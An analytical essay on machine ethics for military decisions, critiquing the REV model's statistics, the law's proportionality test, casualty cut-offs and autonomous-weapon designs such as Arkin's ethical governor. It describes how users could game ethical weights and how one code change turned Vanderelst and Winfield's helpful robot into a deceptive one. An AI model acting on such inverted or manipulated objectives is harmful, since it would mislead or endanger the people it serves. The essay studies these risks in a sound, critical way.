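*V* = (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75

and the rule as printed would send Green's troops into the village.

The casualty figures don't appear in this calculation. An assault that injured 7 civilians instead of 700 would also violate the principle and score 1.00. A user could enter a smaller extent for it, but the paper has no scale for converting casualties into an extent. The user also has to decide what counts as a violation. A lawyer would probably enter 0 for the strike, since the legal test of proportionality doesn't count harm to soldiers. Entering 0 leads to the same choice here, though it might not in a closer case.

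### How well the model agreed with the experts

The team measured agreement with a statistic called Goodman and Kruskal's γ, which they calculated as

γ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of agreements and *D* the number of disagreements. It runs from −1 to 1, and (1 + γ)/2 turns it into a percentage. The calibrated model's γ of −0.065, for example, means that it agreed with 46.8% of the experts' answers.

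| Who or what answered | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| REV model, calibrated | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, recalibrated | 37.8% |
| Military experts | 37.7% |
| All experts, with one another | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | 37.0% |
| Random answers | 36.4% |
| REV model, civilian harm only | 31.1% |
| REV model, equal weights | 17.8% |

The recalibrated Metric is the earlier model with its weights refitted to the answers in this survey. Civilian casualties made up 51% of its valuation and the destruction of friendly utilities about 40%, while intention mattered much less than before. In the best-fitting version of the first Metric, civilian deaths had a weight of 90%. Such a large change suggests that the weights depend heavily on the cases and the panel, and may not reflect a stable military morality.

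The comparison between the two models was also uneven. The Metric was calculated from casualties and damage, while the REV model started from the team's own labels for the principle at stake in each option, which already contained much of the moral judgement.

### Only the order of the weights matters

Reed and colleagues don't report the numbers they entered for violations, but they seem to have used 1 for a violated principle and 0 for the rest. Since each option in the scenarios violates exactly one principle, equal weights would then make every scenario a tie, and the model would always answer "neither". Its 17.8% agreement with the experts would be the share of expert answers that were "neither".

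The result for random answers supports this. The random raters chose "neither" one time in five and each of the two options two times in five. They should therefore have agreed with the experts

0.2 × 17.8% + 0.4 × 82.2% = 36.4%

of the time, which is the figure in the table.

With this coding, each scenario compares two weights, and the answer depends only on which is larger. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would give the same six answers as the calibrated weights, and so would 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The 0 for prospect of success shows only that this principle came last, and a weight of 0.2 would have fitted just as well. So the data don't show that the principle was relatively irrelevant to the experts, although Reed and colleagues interpret the 0 that way and suggest replacing the principle.

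The size of the weights would matter in real planning, where an option can violate more than one principle. Suppose Green has a third plan that violates both necessity and proportionality. With the calibrated weights, it scores 0.90, which is better than the assault's 1.00. With weights of 1.00, 0.70, 0.40 and 0, which fit the survey equally well, it scores 1.10, which is worse. The same problem arises if users enter partial violations. An assault that violates the principle on civilians to an extent of 0.2 beats the strike if proportionality has a weight of 0.25, but loses if the weight is 0.1.

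Reed and colleagues also conclude that harm to civilians wasn't overwhelmingly dominant, unlike in the first Metric. This seems to be supported by the much worse performance of the version that counts only civilian harm. But that version gives the same answers as the calibrated model in all three scenarios where the principle on civilians is at stake. It did worse only because in the other three it can only produce "neither", an answer that few experts gave. Lexical priority, with civilians first and necessity second, would also produce exactly the calibrated model's answers. The survey therefore can't show whether experts trade principles off or rank them strictly.

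The experts' disagreement is better evidence for the conclusion. If "neither" was equally common in all six scenarios, the table implies that about 44% of expert answers in the three civilian scenarios favoured the option that respected the principle on civilians, and 38% the one that violated it. Many experts evidently didn't think civilian harm was decisive.

### Beating the experts

Reed and colleagues report, as their main finding, that a quantitative model can replicate the experts' ethical trade-offs and that it agreed with the experts more often than any other group of raters did, including other experts. There is a simpler explanation for this than the model being better at ethics than the people it learned from.

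Suppose that in every scenario 47% of the experts prefer one option, 35% prefer the other and 18% prefer neither. Two experts chosen at random will then agree with a probability of

0.47² + 0.35² + 0.18² ≈ 0.38

A program that always gives the most popular answer will agree with 47% of them. These figures are very close to the 37.4% and 46.8% in the survey. A list of the six most popular answers, containing no ethical principles, would have beaten the experts by about as much as the model did.

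The team also fitted and judged the model on the same six scenarios. In each round of the calibration, a computer randomly split the experts in half and used one half as the standard for comparison. This let the team measure how well the experts agreed with one another, but it didn't test the model independently, because every expert helped to set the weights over hundreds of splits and the scenarios never changed.

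Leaving ties aside, the team could have found weights that matched the majority in at least five of the six scenarios even if the experts had answered at random. Six scenarios with two options each allow 64 combinations of majority choices. For 24 of these, some ranking of the four principles matches the majority in all six scenarios. For the other 40, some ranking matches it in five.

The existing answers would allow a somewhat fairer test, which is to predict the answer to one scenario from the other five. If the answers to every scenario except the village one match the model, they rank civilians above necessity and necessity above proportionality, which predicts the air strike. The scenarios based on Afghanistan and the Battle of the Bulge can be predicted in the same way. The remaining three can't, because each compares principles that are adjacent in the ranking. Reed and colleagues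 don't publish the answers by scenario, so readers can't run this test themselves.

The reported p-values make some small differences look much more certain than they are. Military experts agreed with the panel 37.7% of the time and non-experts 37.1%, and the paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference. The printed p-values match a calculation that treats 25,525 comparisons from 51 military experts and 55,000 comparisons from 55 non-experts as independent. The comparisons aren't independent, because they come from splitting the same people into new halves a thousand times. With the number of people as the sample size, the same formula gives a p-value of nearly 0.3. By this rough method, the experts' one-point lead over random answers has a p-value of about 0.07, so the survey is weak evidence even for the claim that experts agree with one another more than by chance.

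Reed and colleagues report much less consensus among participants than in the study of the first Metric, and think this may be because they deliberately wrote hard dilemmas. One participant "struggled with balancing ethics with experiences/opinions" and tended to give answers near the middle of the scale. The disagreement may be more useful to a commander than the verdict. If the model rates the air strike as the lesser violation, she could easily assume that experts would agree, when a large minority might choose the assault.

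### Context, misuse and later work

The model gives each principle the same weight in every situation. Reed and colleagues doubt this is right, since self-defence may matter more than justice in one situation and less in another. They think separate weights for different kinds of scenario might improve the model, but that defining the kinds and finding weights for each would be very difficult. Their survey has only one scenario for each pair of principles, so it can't show whether even the order of the weights is stable across situations. Experts who chose the air strike may have been reacting to 700 civilian and 5,000 combatant casualties, and might have chosen the assault if the figures had been 7 and 50,000.

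They also warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan. Locking the weights, as the designers of the first Metric did, wouldn't solve the problem. An officer who wants the assault could claim that it only half violates the principle on civilians, because the harm is unintended, and enter 0.5. He could also claim that the strike violates necessity as well as proportionality, because Green hasn't tried to negotiate. The assault would then score 0.50 and the strike 0.90, with the weights unchanged. Reed and Jones had warned of the same danger in Tackett's version of the Metric.

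The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* classes the REV model as duty-based and reports that it performs at the level of human experts. That is a low standard, because the experts agreed with one another only one percentage point more often than random answers agreed with them. But the team did compare its model with people, while more than half of the systems in the survey had only an informal evaluation or none.

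Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague had already weighed duties in this way in W.D., a program they introduced in 2004 that used Ross's duties. The user entered how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the program chose the action with the highest weighted total. W.D. could therefore give an action credit for the duties it satisfied, whereas the REV model counts only violations.

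Reed and colleagues suggest trying the approach in law and medicine, and using scenarios with more than two options or letting participants devise their own. A more basic problem is that machine ethics has no benchmarks. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* recommends that experts in each field assemble typical cases along with answers they agree on. The six REV scenarios couldn't serve as a benchmark, because the experts didn't agree on the answers. Easier cases would test whether the model at least reaches conclusions almost everyone accepts, such as that Green may not bomb a crowded market to recapture an empty observation post.

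## The law's proportionality test compared with maximising utility

In the REV model, proportionality is one of four principles, and a principle with a higher weight can override it. In the law of war it is a prohibition, so an attack that fails the test is illegal whatever its other merits. But a commander who applies the test has to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, which looks much like a utility calculation. Some authors want to turn the test into one, mainly so that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, could comply with it.

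### The rule and the duty to take precautions

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports how about 20 military, government and academic experts interpreted these words at a 2016 meeting in Quebec, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) organised with Université Laval.

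Because of the words "expected" and "anticipated", a commander has to judge an attack on the information reasonably available at the time. If Green's planners have good reason to think a Purple depot is empty, but families are sheltering inside, their deaths don't make the attack disproportionate. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, thinks this is the right standard for deciding whether to blame a commander, but that the actual results matter for deciding whether the harm was just. He adds that armies have a duty to improve their predictions. In the Second World War, American commanders needed 108 bombers, dropping 648 bombs, for a 96% chance of two hits on a German power plant. They could be sure that most of the bombs would miss, but couldn't tell where they would land.

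A "concrete and direct" advantage can't be barely perceptible or appear only in the long term. A British manual rules out a "pious hope" that the attack might eventually improve the military situation. The advantage must also be military, so most lawyers don't count damage to the enemy population's morale. Several states count the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of each part. For example, in 1944 the Allies bombed bridges and airfields around Calais mainly to mislead the Germans about where they would land, and each raid had little value by itself.

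"Excessive" is the least defined word in the test. Gisel notes that the examples in military manuals are usually obvious. Bombing a refugee camp because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers is disproportionate, while bombing an ammunition dump as a farmer ploughs the next field is proportionate. Canada's code of conduct for its forces has examples closer to the village case. Under the code, attacking an occupied village at an important crossroads is proportionate even if civilians will be hurt, but completely destroying a town to eliminate a small pocket of enemy troops is not. Green's assault looks more like the attack on the village, but the code doesn't specify how many casualties would make such an attack disproportionate.

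Lawyers also disagree about doubtful cases. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol holds that civilians' interests should prevail when there is reason for hesitation. The philosopher Zając (2023) cites the legal scholar Gary Solis for the opposite reading, that close cases aren't violations. The International Criminal Court's statute sets a stricter test for convicting a commander of a war crime, requiring the harm to be "clearly" excessive.

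An attack can pass this test and still be illegal, because the Protocol separately requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Green's air strike would free the village without civilian casualties, so a lawyer could argue that this duty rules out the assault even if 700 casualties aren't excessive. According to the Quebec experts, US forces assess proportionality after taking precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some experts worried that officers who leave it to the end may assume an attack is proportionate just because they took every precaution. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that armies must exhaust precautions both before and during the assessment.

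### A cap and a maximum

Suppose that Green could measure military advantage and civilian harm on the same scale, and that harm is excessive when it exceeds half the advantage. The law doesn't set a ratio, so this one is invented. Green is considering two attacks.

| | Advantage | Harm | Advantage minus harm | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option X** | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes, the limit is 3 |
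| **Option Y** | 20 | 12 | 8 | No, the limit is 10 |

A planner who maximises advantage minus harm chooses Y, which the cap forbids. The cap is therefore a constraint, but it rises with the advantage, so Y would be legal if its advantage were 24.

Doubling the weight on harm brings the two methods closer. X then scores 6 − 2 = 4 and Y scores 20 − 24 = −4, which is worse than the 0 for not attacking. In general, an attack is within this cap whenever its advantage minus twice its harm is at least 0. So a utility can represent the cap, as long as Green uses it only to compare each attack with not attacking.

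The methods still differ when several attacks pass. An attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4 scores 2 on the doubled scale. A maximiser has to prefer X, which scores 4, but the cap permits either and never obliges Green to attack. The duty to take precautions does require Green to compare ways of attacking. If Green could carry out the same attack at night with a harm of 1 and no loss of advantage, it would have to wait. The Quebec experts pointed out that waiting often has a military disadvantage, for example because fewer enemy fighters are in the building at night.

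### The search for a common unit

In practice, commanders have no common scale for military advantage and civilian harm. The advantage may be captured ground or destroyed tanks, while the harm is dead and injured civilians and ruined homes. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal called the comparison one "between unlike quantities and values".

One solution is to count lives on both sides. At the Quebec meeting, an expert suggested that this is possible when a strike prevents an attack on civilians, because the advantage can then also be counted in civilian lives. The same approach can cover soldiers if there is an exchange rate between their lives and those of civilians. Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, thinks a nation must trade its own soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Zając applies this rate to an American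 captain in Afghanistan who was under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and child. The rate permits the attack if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but it would have forbidden the attack if the captain had seen two mothers with two children each.

Zając notes that such clear cases are rare. Staffs can often estimate how many people an attack will kill, but seldom how many it will save, because the value of destroying a tank depends on the rest of the battle. The Quebec experts agreed that military advantage varies with context. Killing an enemy commander might be very valuable in a conventional war but much less so in a counter-insurgency, where civilian deaths can turn the population against the attacker. Nearly all of them agreed that one civilian life counts as much as another in any conflict. In the village case, a resident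 who sympathises with Purple therefore counts as much as one who sympathises with Green.

The experts said officers learn to make the comparison in training, by working through scenarios and discussing their answers until making it becomes more natural. This training could give officers in one army similar standards, but some of the experts had heard officers from different armies give radically different answers to the same scenario.

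### Proportionality as a calculation

Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), argues that proportionality is a utilitarian principle. Jeremy Bentham, who developed classical utilitarianism in the eighteenth century, approved of an action if it increased happiness more than it reduced it. Winter thinks the law likewise permits an attack if its military gain exceeds its harm. Lives saved and injuries prevented would go on one side of the calculation, and lives lost and injuries caused on the other. Before anyone deployed an autonomous weapon, officials, lawyers, ethicists and officers would assign values using Bentham's seven dimensions, which include how intense an effect is, how long it lasts, how likely it is and how many people it affects. The weapon would then add up both sides and classify the attack as proportionate or disproportionate.

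Winter wants the calculation to include everything, so a state that counts the advantage of a whole operation instead of the advantage of destroying a single tank should also count long-term harm, including harm to mental health. He hopes that states will publish their values and perhaps agree to give harm extra weight.

This rule caps harm at the point where it equals the gain, although Winter calls it utilitarian. It permits both X and Y, whereas a utilitarian would have to choose the better one. It may also be stricter than the law, since harm slightly greater than the gain isn't obviously "excessive". Winter claims that putting numbers on harm and gain is more objective than relying on an individual's judgement. A committee would still have to judge how many serious injuries are as bad as a death, but it would do so in advance, with time to think and out of danger.

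Zając divides the proportionality test into three parts: estimating the harm, assessing the advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He doesn't expect machines to make the last judgement in the foreseeable future. He thinks software could estimate the harm, which he describes as physics rather than ethics, and that people could sometimes do the other two parts ahead of time. He proposes three ways to use this division.

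| | What people decide in advance | What the weapon works out |
|---|---|---|
| **Areas without civilians** | Where and when the weapon may operate | Whether an attack would cause more than negligible harm |
| **Specific targets** | The target and the most harm its destruction can justify | The expected harm, and whether it is within the limit |
| **"Price tags"** | A limit for each class of target, such as tanks, in one sector | Whether an object belongs to the class, the expected harm, and whether it is within the limit |

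In each case the output is permission to attack or an order to hold fire. Zając thinks keeping to areas without civilians would still allow most naval and almost all aerial combat. The limit for a specific target has an expiry date because the target's value can change. A rail link will probably be as important to the enemy tomorrow as it is today, but a building at the centre of a defence may lose its value within an hour. Commanders would revise the limits every few days. The weapon would have no information about whether a particular tank was blocking a vital road, so it would count only the general value of destroying a tank, and would tend to be more cautious than a human.

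The price tags are also caps, despite their name. A weapon with a limit of two civilians for a tank could attack any tank as long as the expected civilian deaths were no more than two. It wouldn't look for the tank that offered the best ratio of advantage to harm.

Maathuis, in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), puts the whole test into formulas. The inputs for an attack *x* are the possible harms, the importance of each military objective, and the probabilities of causing the harms and achieving the objectives. The model combines these into a figure for collateral damage, CD(*x*), and one for military advantage, MA(*x*). It then applies two thresholds:

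- the attack is proportional if MA(*x*) ≥ *α* × CD(*x*)
- the attack is disproportional if CD(*x*) > *β* × MA(*x*).

If *α* is 2 and *β* is 0.5, this is the same cap as in the example, and the model forbids Y. But the two conditions give every option exactly one verdict only if *β* is 1/*α*. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, Y gets no verdict, because 20 is less than 24 and 12 isn't greater than 20. Maathuis doesn't give values for the thresholds.

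Maathuis ran the model on 1,000 simulated scenarios, and it classed 630 as proportional and 370 as disproportional. These figures depend on the thresholds and the mix of scenarios, so we can't infer anything about real attacks from them. She doesn't compare the model's classifications with the judgements of lawyers or commanders.

### Objections to the numbers

Lawyers mostly object to relying on numbers alone. The Quebec experts described software that estimates civilian harm from the weapon, the location and the time of day, but stressed that this covers only one side of the comparison. Some armies also use a matrix that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high. High harm for a low advantage is immediately considered excessive, and certain other combinations go to a more senior officer. Many of the experts found such tools very useful for supporting a commander's decision, but not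 for replacing it. One warned that an officer with a checklist may tick every box without considering the whole situation. Zając objects that matrices lead officers to argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

*Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, criticises the wider trend of turning ethical and legal judgements into numerical thresholds, and warns that data often overshadow humanitarian concerns. Under US Air Force guidance, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, commanders should be able to explain why a target matters and why its value outweighs the harm. A price tag does not provide these reasons, and neither did the weights in the Metric of Evil.

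Several lawyers have specifically rejected assigning numerical values to targets and civilian lives. Louise Doswald-Beck wrote that "it is impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Marcus Wagner argued that nobody can know in advance how much destroying a radar installation at a particular moment will be worth. Daniele Amoroso argued that the method trivialises the judgement by making it merely quantitative.

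Zając agrees that nobody could defend a figure like 241 civilians for a factory. But he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually isn't. If even these judgements were impossible, commanders and courts couldn't apply the rule at all. He answers Wagner by pointing out that shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so armies already act on judgements made before impact. He answers the charge of inhumanity by pointing out that doctors use rules drawn up in advance to decide which casualties to treat first.

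This shows that some limits are defensible. It doesn't help much with choosing one, because the weapon needs a single number and 1 to 100 is a wide range. The Quebec experts had the same difficulty with an attack that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and damage a school. The expert who described it thought there was no straightforward answer. Most of the others were content for the law to leave commanders some discretion.

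### How far experts agree

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how much experts' judgements differ. They surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Each participant considered one attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base. The descriptions specified that the same advantage could not be gained in a less deadly way.

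Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of deaths that they had to specify. Academics and officers usually gave a number, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three answers. The table shows these numbers, which come from an earlier report on the same experiment by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.

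| Maximum civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters:** median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Mean | 2,027 | 11,448 | 53,393 |
| **Air base:** median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |
| Mean | 527 | 30,888 | 90,259 |

The means are so high because a few people gave very large numbers. Even without the extreme answers, the disagreement is wide. If the attack on the headquarters would kill 150 civilians, at least a quarter of the academics who gave a number would forbid it, because their limit was 50 deaths or fewer. At least another quarter would permit it even if it killed 500.

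Experts seem to know which facts should affect their answer, but not by how much. On average, both academics and officers responded to the value of the target, accepting more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The difference for the public wasn't statistically significant. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* describes an earlier experiment in which 331 legal experts also took relevant facts into account when they judged targeted killings.

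Nationality mattered more than academic field or combat experience, neither of which explained the disagreement. Americans and non-Americans differed in how closely they agreed among themselves. According to *Study Reveals*, the Israel Democracy Institute's article about the experiment, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

Some of the disagreement may be about the military advantage. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the experiment didn't specify the value of the targets. One participant may therefore have imagined a headquarters whose loss would end the war, and another a headquarters that the enemy could replace in a week. The experiment can't separate this from disagreement about the value of civilian lives. Either way, a programmer who needed a single value for civilian lives would have a problem, because the limits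 at the two ends of the academics' middle range differ by a factor of ten.

*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up by three of the researchers, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It recommends approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen, a law professor who commented on the study, draws the more practical lesson that the law should focus on what an army does before it decides to attack and on how it investigates civilian casualties afterwards.

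### Casualty cut-off values

Armies already use numbers to control strikes. A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which an officer needs a superior's approval. Gisel cites a discussion of the different values for Iraq in 2003 and Afghanistan in 2009. The Quebec experts reported that the cut-off had fallen in recent conflicts from double to single digits, and sometimes to zero. The orders made an exception for troops under enemy fire.

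Suppose a colonel has a cut-off of 10 civilian casualties. She can't order a strike on a headquarters that would cause 12, but a general may approve it if the military advantage is great enough. She has the authority to order a strike on a lone rifleman that would cause nine, but proportionality would almost certainly forbid it. The cut-off therefore limits the colonel's authority and, for the army as a whole, determines who must approve a strike. It can't replace the legal test because it doesn't take account of the military advantage.

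The cut-off also doesn't imply that any particular target is worth ten civilians, so it isn't a price. It could become one in practice if staff officers treated every strike below the cut-off as already justified. A separate cut-off for each kind of target would be closer to Zając's price tags, especially if no superior could approve a strike above it.

Some of the Quebec experts objected that sending a decision to a superior only moves the problem, because a general has no better definition of "excessive" than a colonel does. Others thought generals had advantages, including more information, more legal advice and distance from the fighting. A general is also less likely to approve a doubtful strike just because the staff has spent weeks tracking the target. And a colonel who has to explain in writing why a target matters may decide that it isn't important enough to justify the strike. But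 allies can get around the cut-off for higher approval. The experts knew of coalition missions where a country without a cut-off carried out the attack in place of one that would have needed that approval.

Some policies set a limit on expected civilian harm for everyone. NATO applied a standard of "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury in its 2011 air campaign in Libya. US presidential guidance from 2013 required near certainty that strikes on terrorists outside areas of active hostilities wouldn't injure or kill non-combatants. NATO and the US government described their standards as stricter than the law. Governments can relax such policies when they expect a different kind of war. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes an effort by some US military lawyers to define how the law applies to large-scale combat against an adversary such as China.

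In US practice, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a strike may go ahead only if the projected civilian harm is below an authorised level. This test takes the number of civilians near the target as given, although both sides' earlier decisions help determine it. The article argues that Israel's evacuation orders in Gaza crowded civilians into areas that came under repeated attack, and that this called for more restraint. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, examines allegations that Israel's strikes were systematically disproportionate. It emphasises Hamas's use of human shields and argues that nobody can assess one side's actions without considering the other's.

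A cut-off, like a limit on the risk of each attack, doesn't restrict the total. Fifty strikes could each cause nine civilian casualties without reaching the colonel's limit of 10. In the *Kupreškić* case, judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together be illegal. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing, however, concluded that attacks that are each lawful don't become a crime just because there are many of them.

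## Robots that apply rules before they weigh options

Officers can argue about whether an attack is excessive, but an autonomous weapon needs a test that a program can run. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the Army Research Office, built a prototype that checks prohibitions before it weighs options. They called it the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

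### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a component bolted on between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into true or false statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
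2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, an army's orders on when its forces may fire. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one must require the robot to fire, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged".
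5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable collateral damage.
6. It lets the attack go ahead if every check succeeds. Otherwise it suppresses the attack and reports any constraint that blocked it.

The prohibitions are constraints, because nothing in the later steps can outweigh them. The fifth step combines a cap on collateral damage with a search. The team rated the military necessity of each target from 1 to 5. In their illustrative table, a target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies low damage, a 3 or 4 medium damage, and a 5 high damage. Because high is the top category, the table sets no limit for the most important targets, whereas the law's proportionality test applies to every target.

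The team tested the governor on a simulated drone in MissionLab, their own software for planning and simulating robot missions. They programmed the drone to attack every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could restrain it. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the zone where the drone was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

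In another scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles. In the team's invented figures, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and has a 20% chance of destroying a convoy, compared with 2,000 feet and 90% for the bomb.

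The governor didn't weigh the bomb's greater effectiveness against the passengers' lives, although a commander might defend choosing the bomb on those figures. Its algorithm minimises harm for one weapon at a time. It starts with the most effective weapon and finds the least harmful position for it, then tries a less effective weapon only if the harm is over the limit or every position breaks a prohibition.

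Arkin's team also gave the robot a variable called guilt, but did not suggest that it felt any. Guilt rises when an attack does more collateral damage than the robot predicted, or when an operator criticises the robot. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Unlike a casualty cut-off for each strike, this restricts the robot over a whole mission. But if 50 strikes each killed nine civilians, as the robot had predicted, its guilt would stay at zero unless an operator criticised it.

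Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he didn't know whether the Defense Department intended to use the design. He said that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback.

### Separate tests for separate rules

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, follow the steps that NATO commanders use to choose targets. Each legal test has its own module, so a commander could delegate one test to a machine and carry out the rest herself. One group of modules lists the possible attacks, removes any aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the results of the others, and puts numbers on their military advantage and their effect on civilians. These modules can use machine learning. A second group applies explicit rules, so that investigators can later find out why an attack passed. To pass, an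 attack must meet five conditions:

- No other target offers the same advantage with less harm to civilians.
- The harm isn't excessive compared with the advantage.
- No other attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- The attack achieves at least what the commander asked for.
- The weapon doesn't break a treaty.

The device ranks the attacks that pass by military advantage. If none passes, it doesn't attack.

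The formula printed for the second condition seems to be a mistake, because it makes an attack harder to justify the greater its military advantage. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, give a clearer version, in which an attack is legal if

harm / advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the limit. Setting *p* at 0.5 gives the same cap as in the invented example of harm that may not exceed half the advantage.

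The third condition, though listed as a constraint, selects the attack with the best ratio of advantage to harm. It usually leaves only one attack, so the final ranking rarely matters. Combined with the other conditions, it can also rule out every attack. Suppose the device can choose between an attack with an advantage of 6 and a harm of 1, and a small raid with an advantage of 1 and a harm of 0.1. The raid has the better ratio, so the larger attack fails the third condition. If the commander needs an advantage of at least 5, the raid fails the fourth. The device then does nothing, although the larger attack may be lawful. Comparing ratios only among attacks that meet the other conditions would solve this.

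The rules still require utilities, because four of the five conditions compare expected values. Only the treaty condition could work without them. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the harm and the advantage is the hardest and most controversial part, and they leave open the details of the modules that would do this.

### A robot that scores consequences

A robot can also do without prohibitions and choose whichever action has the best predicted result. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built one to show how easily someone could misuse it. They based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. A humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall played the part of the human, with two marked spots on the floor as the cups. A second robot, the helper, had the right answer stored in its software.

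About once a second, the helper's software worked out which spot the player was heading for and simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot. It assumed that the player would go wherever the helper pointed. It then scored the predicted result of each action for the player:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance between the player's final position and the wrong spot. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong spot and 0.92 half a metre away, so it is almost a yes-or-no answer.

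The helper waved its arms to point out the right spot when the player headed for the wrong one, and didn't interfere when the player was already going the right way. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the software used the helper's own score instead of the player's, and the helper walked to the right spot itself, whatever the player was doing. When they then used the negative of the player's score, the helper pointed to the wrong spot whenever the player was heading for the right one.

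The experiment was small, and the player was a machine programmed to follow the helper's advice, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the number of trials. Software that can predict which action would help a person most can also predict which would hurt them most, and the sign of one term determines which of the two the robot chooses.

Rules are no harder to change, since each of the governor's prohibitions has a setting that makes it active or inactive. Without the prohibitions, the simulated drone would have had much less to stop it from attacking every enemy it identified. Arkin's team wanted to require two keys for any change to the prohibitions that came from the law of war. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer and concluded that legislation should be used to prevent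 misuse.

### The village case

Suppose Green gives the village case to a robot force that considers only casualties, with each civilian counting as much as *w* soldiers. The two plans tie when *w* is about 7, so the robots bomb the base if *w* is higher and attack the village if it is lower.

The ethical governor would probably block both plans, because the assault destroys two cultural sites and the strike damages ten landmarks. Purple would then keep the village, and the governor would never compare 700 civilian casualties with 5,000 military ones.

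This result depends on how the team coded one rule. They describe it as prohibiting attacks on cultural property, but their logical formula prohibits attacks on any target near a cultural landmark. If the formula matched the description, both plans would pass the prohibitions as long as Green wasn't aiming at the landmarks. The decision would then depend on the collateral damage table. If the staff rated the assault's harm as high and the strike's as medium, the governor would allow the strike at a necessity of 3 or more and the assault only at 5. At 5 it would allow whichever plan the robots' software proposed, because it vetoes attacks and doesn't choose between targets.

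The model by Zurek and colleagues does select a plan. If Green's planners assign both plans the same military advantage, and 700 casualties count as more harm than the damaged landmarks and utilities, the air strike passes and the assault fails. The model doesn't count the Purple soldiers' deaths as harm. If the planners treat the destruction of enemy forces as an advantage, the 5,000 casualties count in favour of the strike.

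When the governor blocks every attack, the robot holds its fire, which the governor always permits. Holding fire isn't always right. If Purple's soldiers started killing villagers, Green's robots would still hold their fire because of the landmarks. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* points out that refusing to let a machine act doesn't avoid the moral problem. A weighted design can also choose to do nothing, but only if somebody has scored that option. With *w* at 14, the robots would leave Purple in the village if the occupation counted the same as 4,000 military casualties, and would bomb the base if it counted the same as 6,000.

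Rules can also conflict when one is a prohibition and the other an obligation, and in the governor the prohibition always takes precedence. Prohibitions can't conflict with one another, since holding fire satisfies all of them. If a programmer enters Green's promise never to attack the village as a prohibition, and its promise to free the village as an obligation, the robots will keep the first promise and break the second, so the programmer will have settled the dilemma, perhaps without noticing it.

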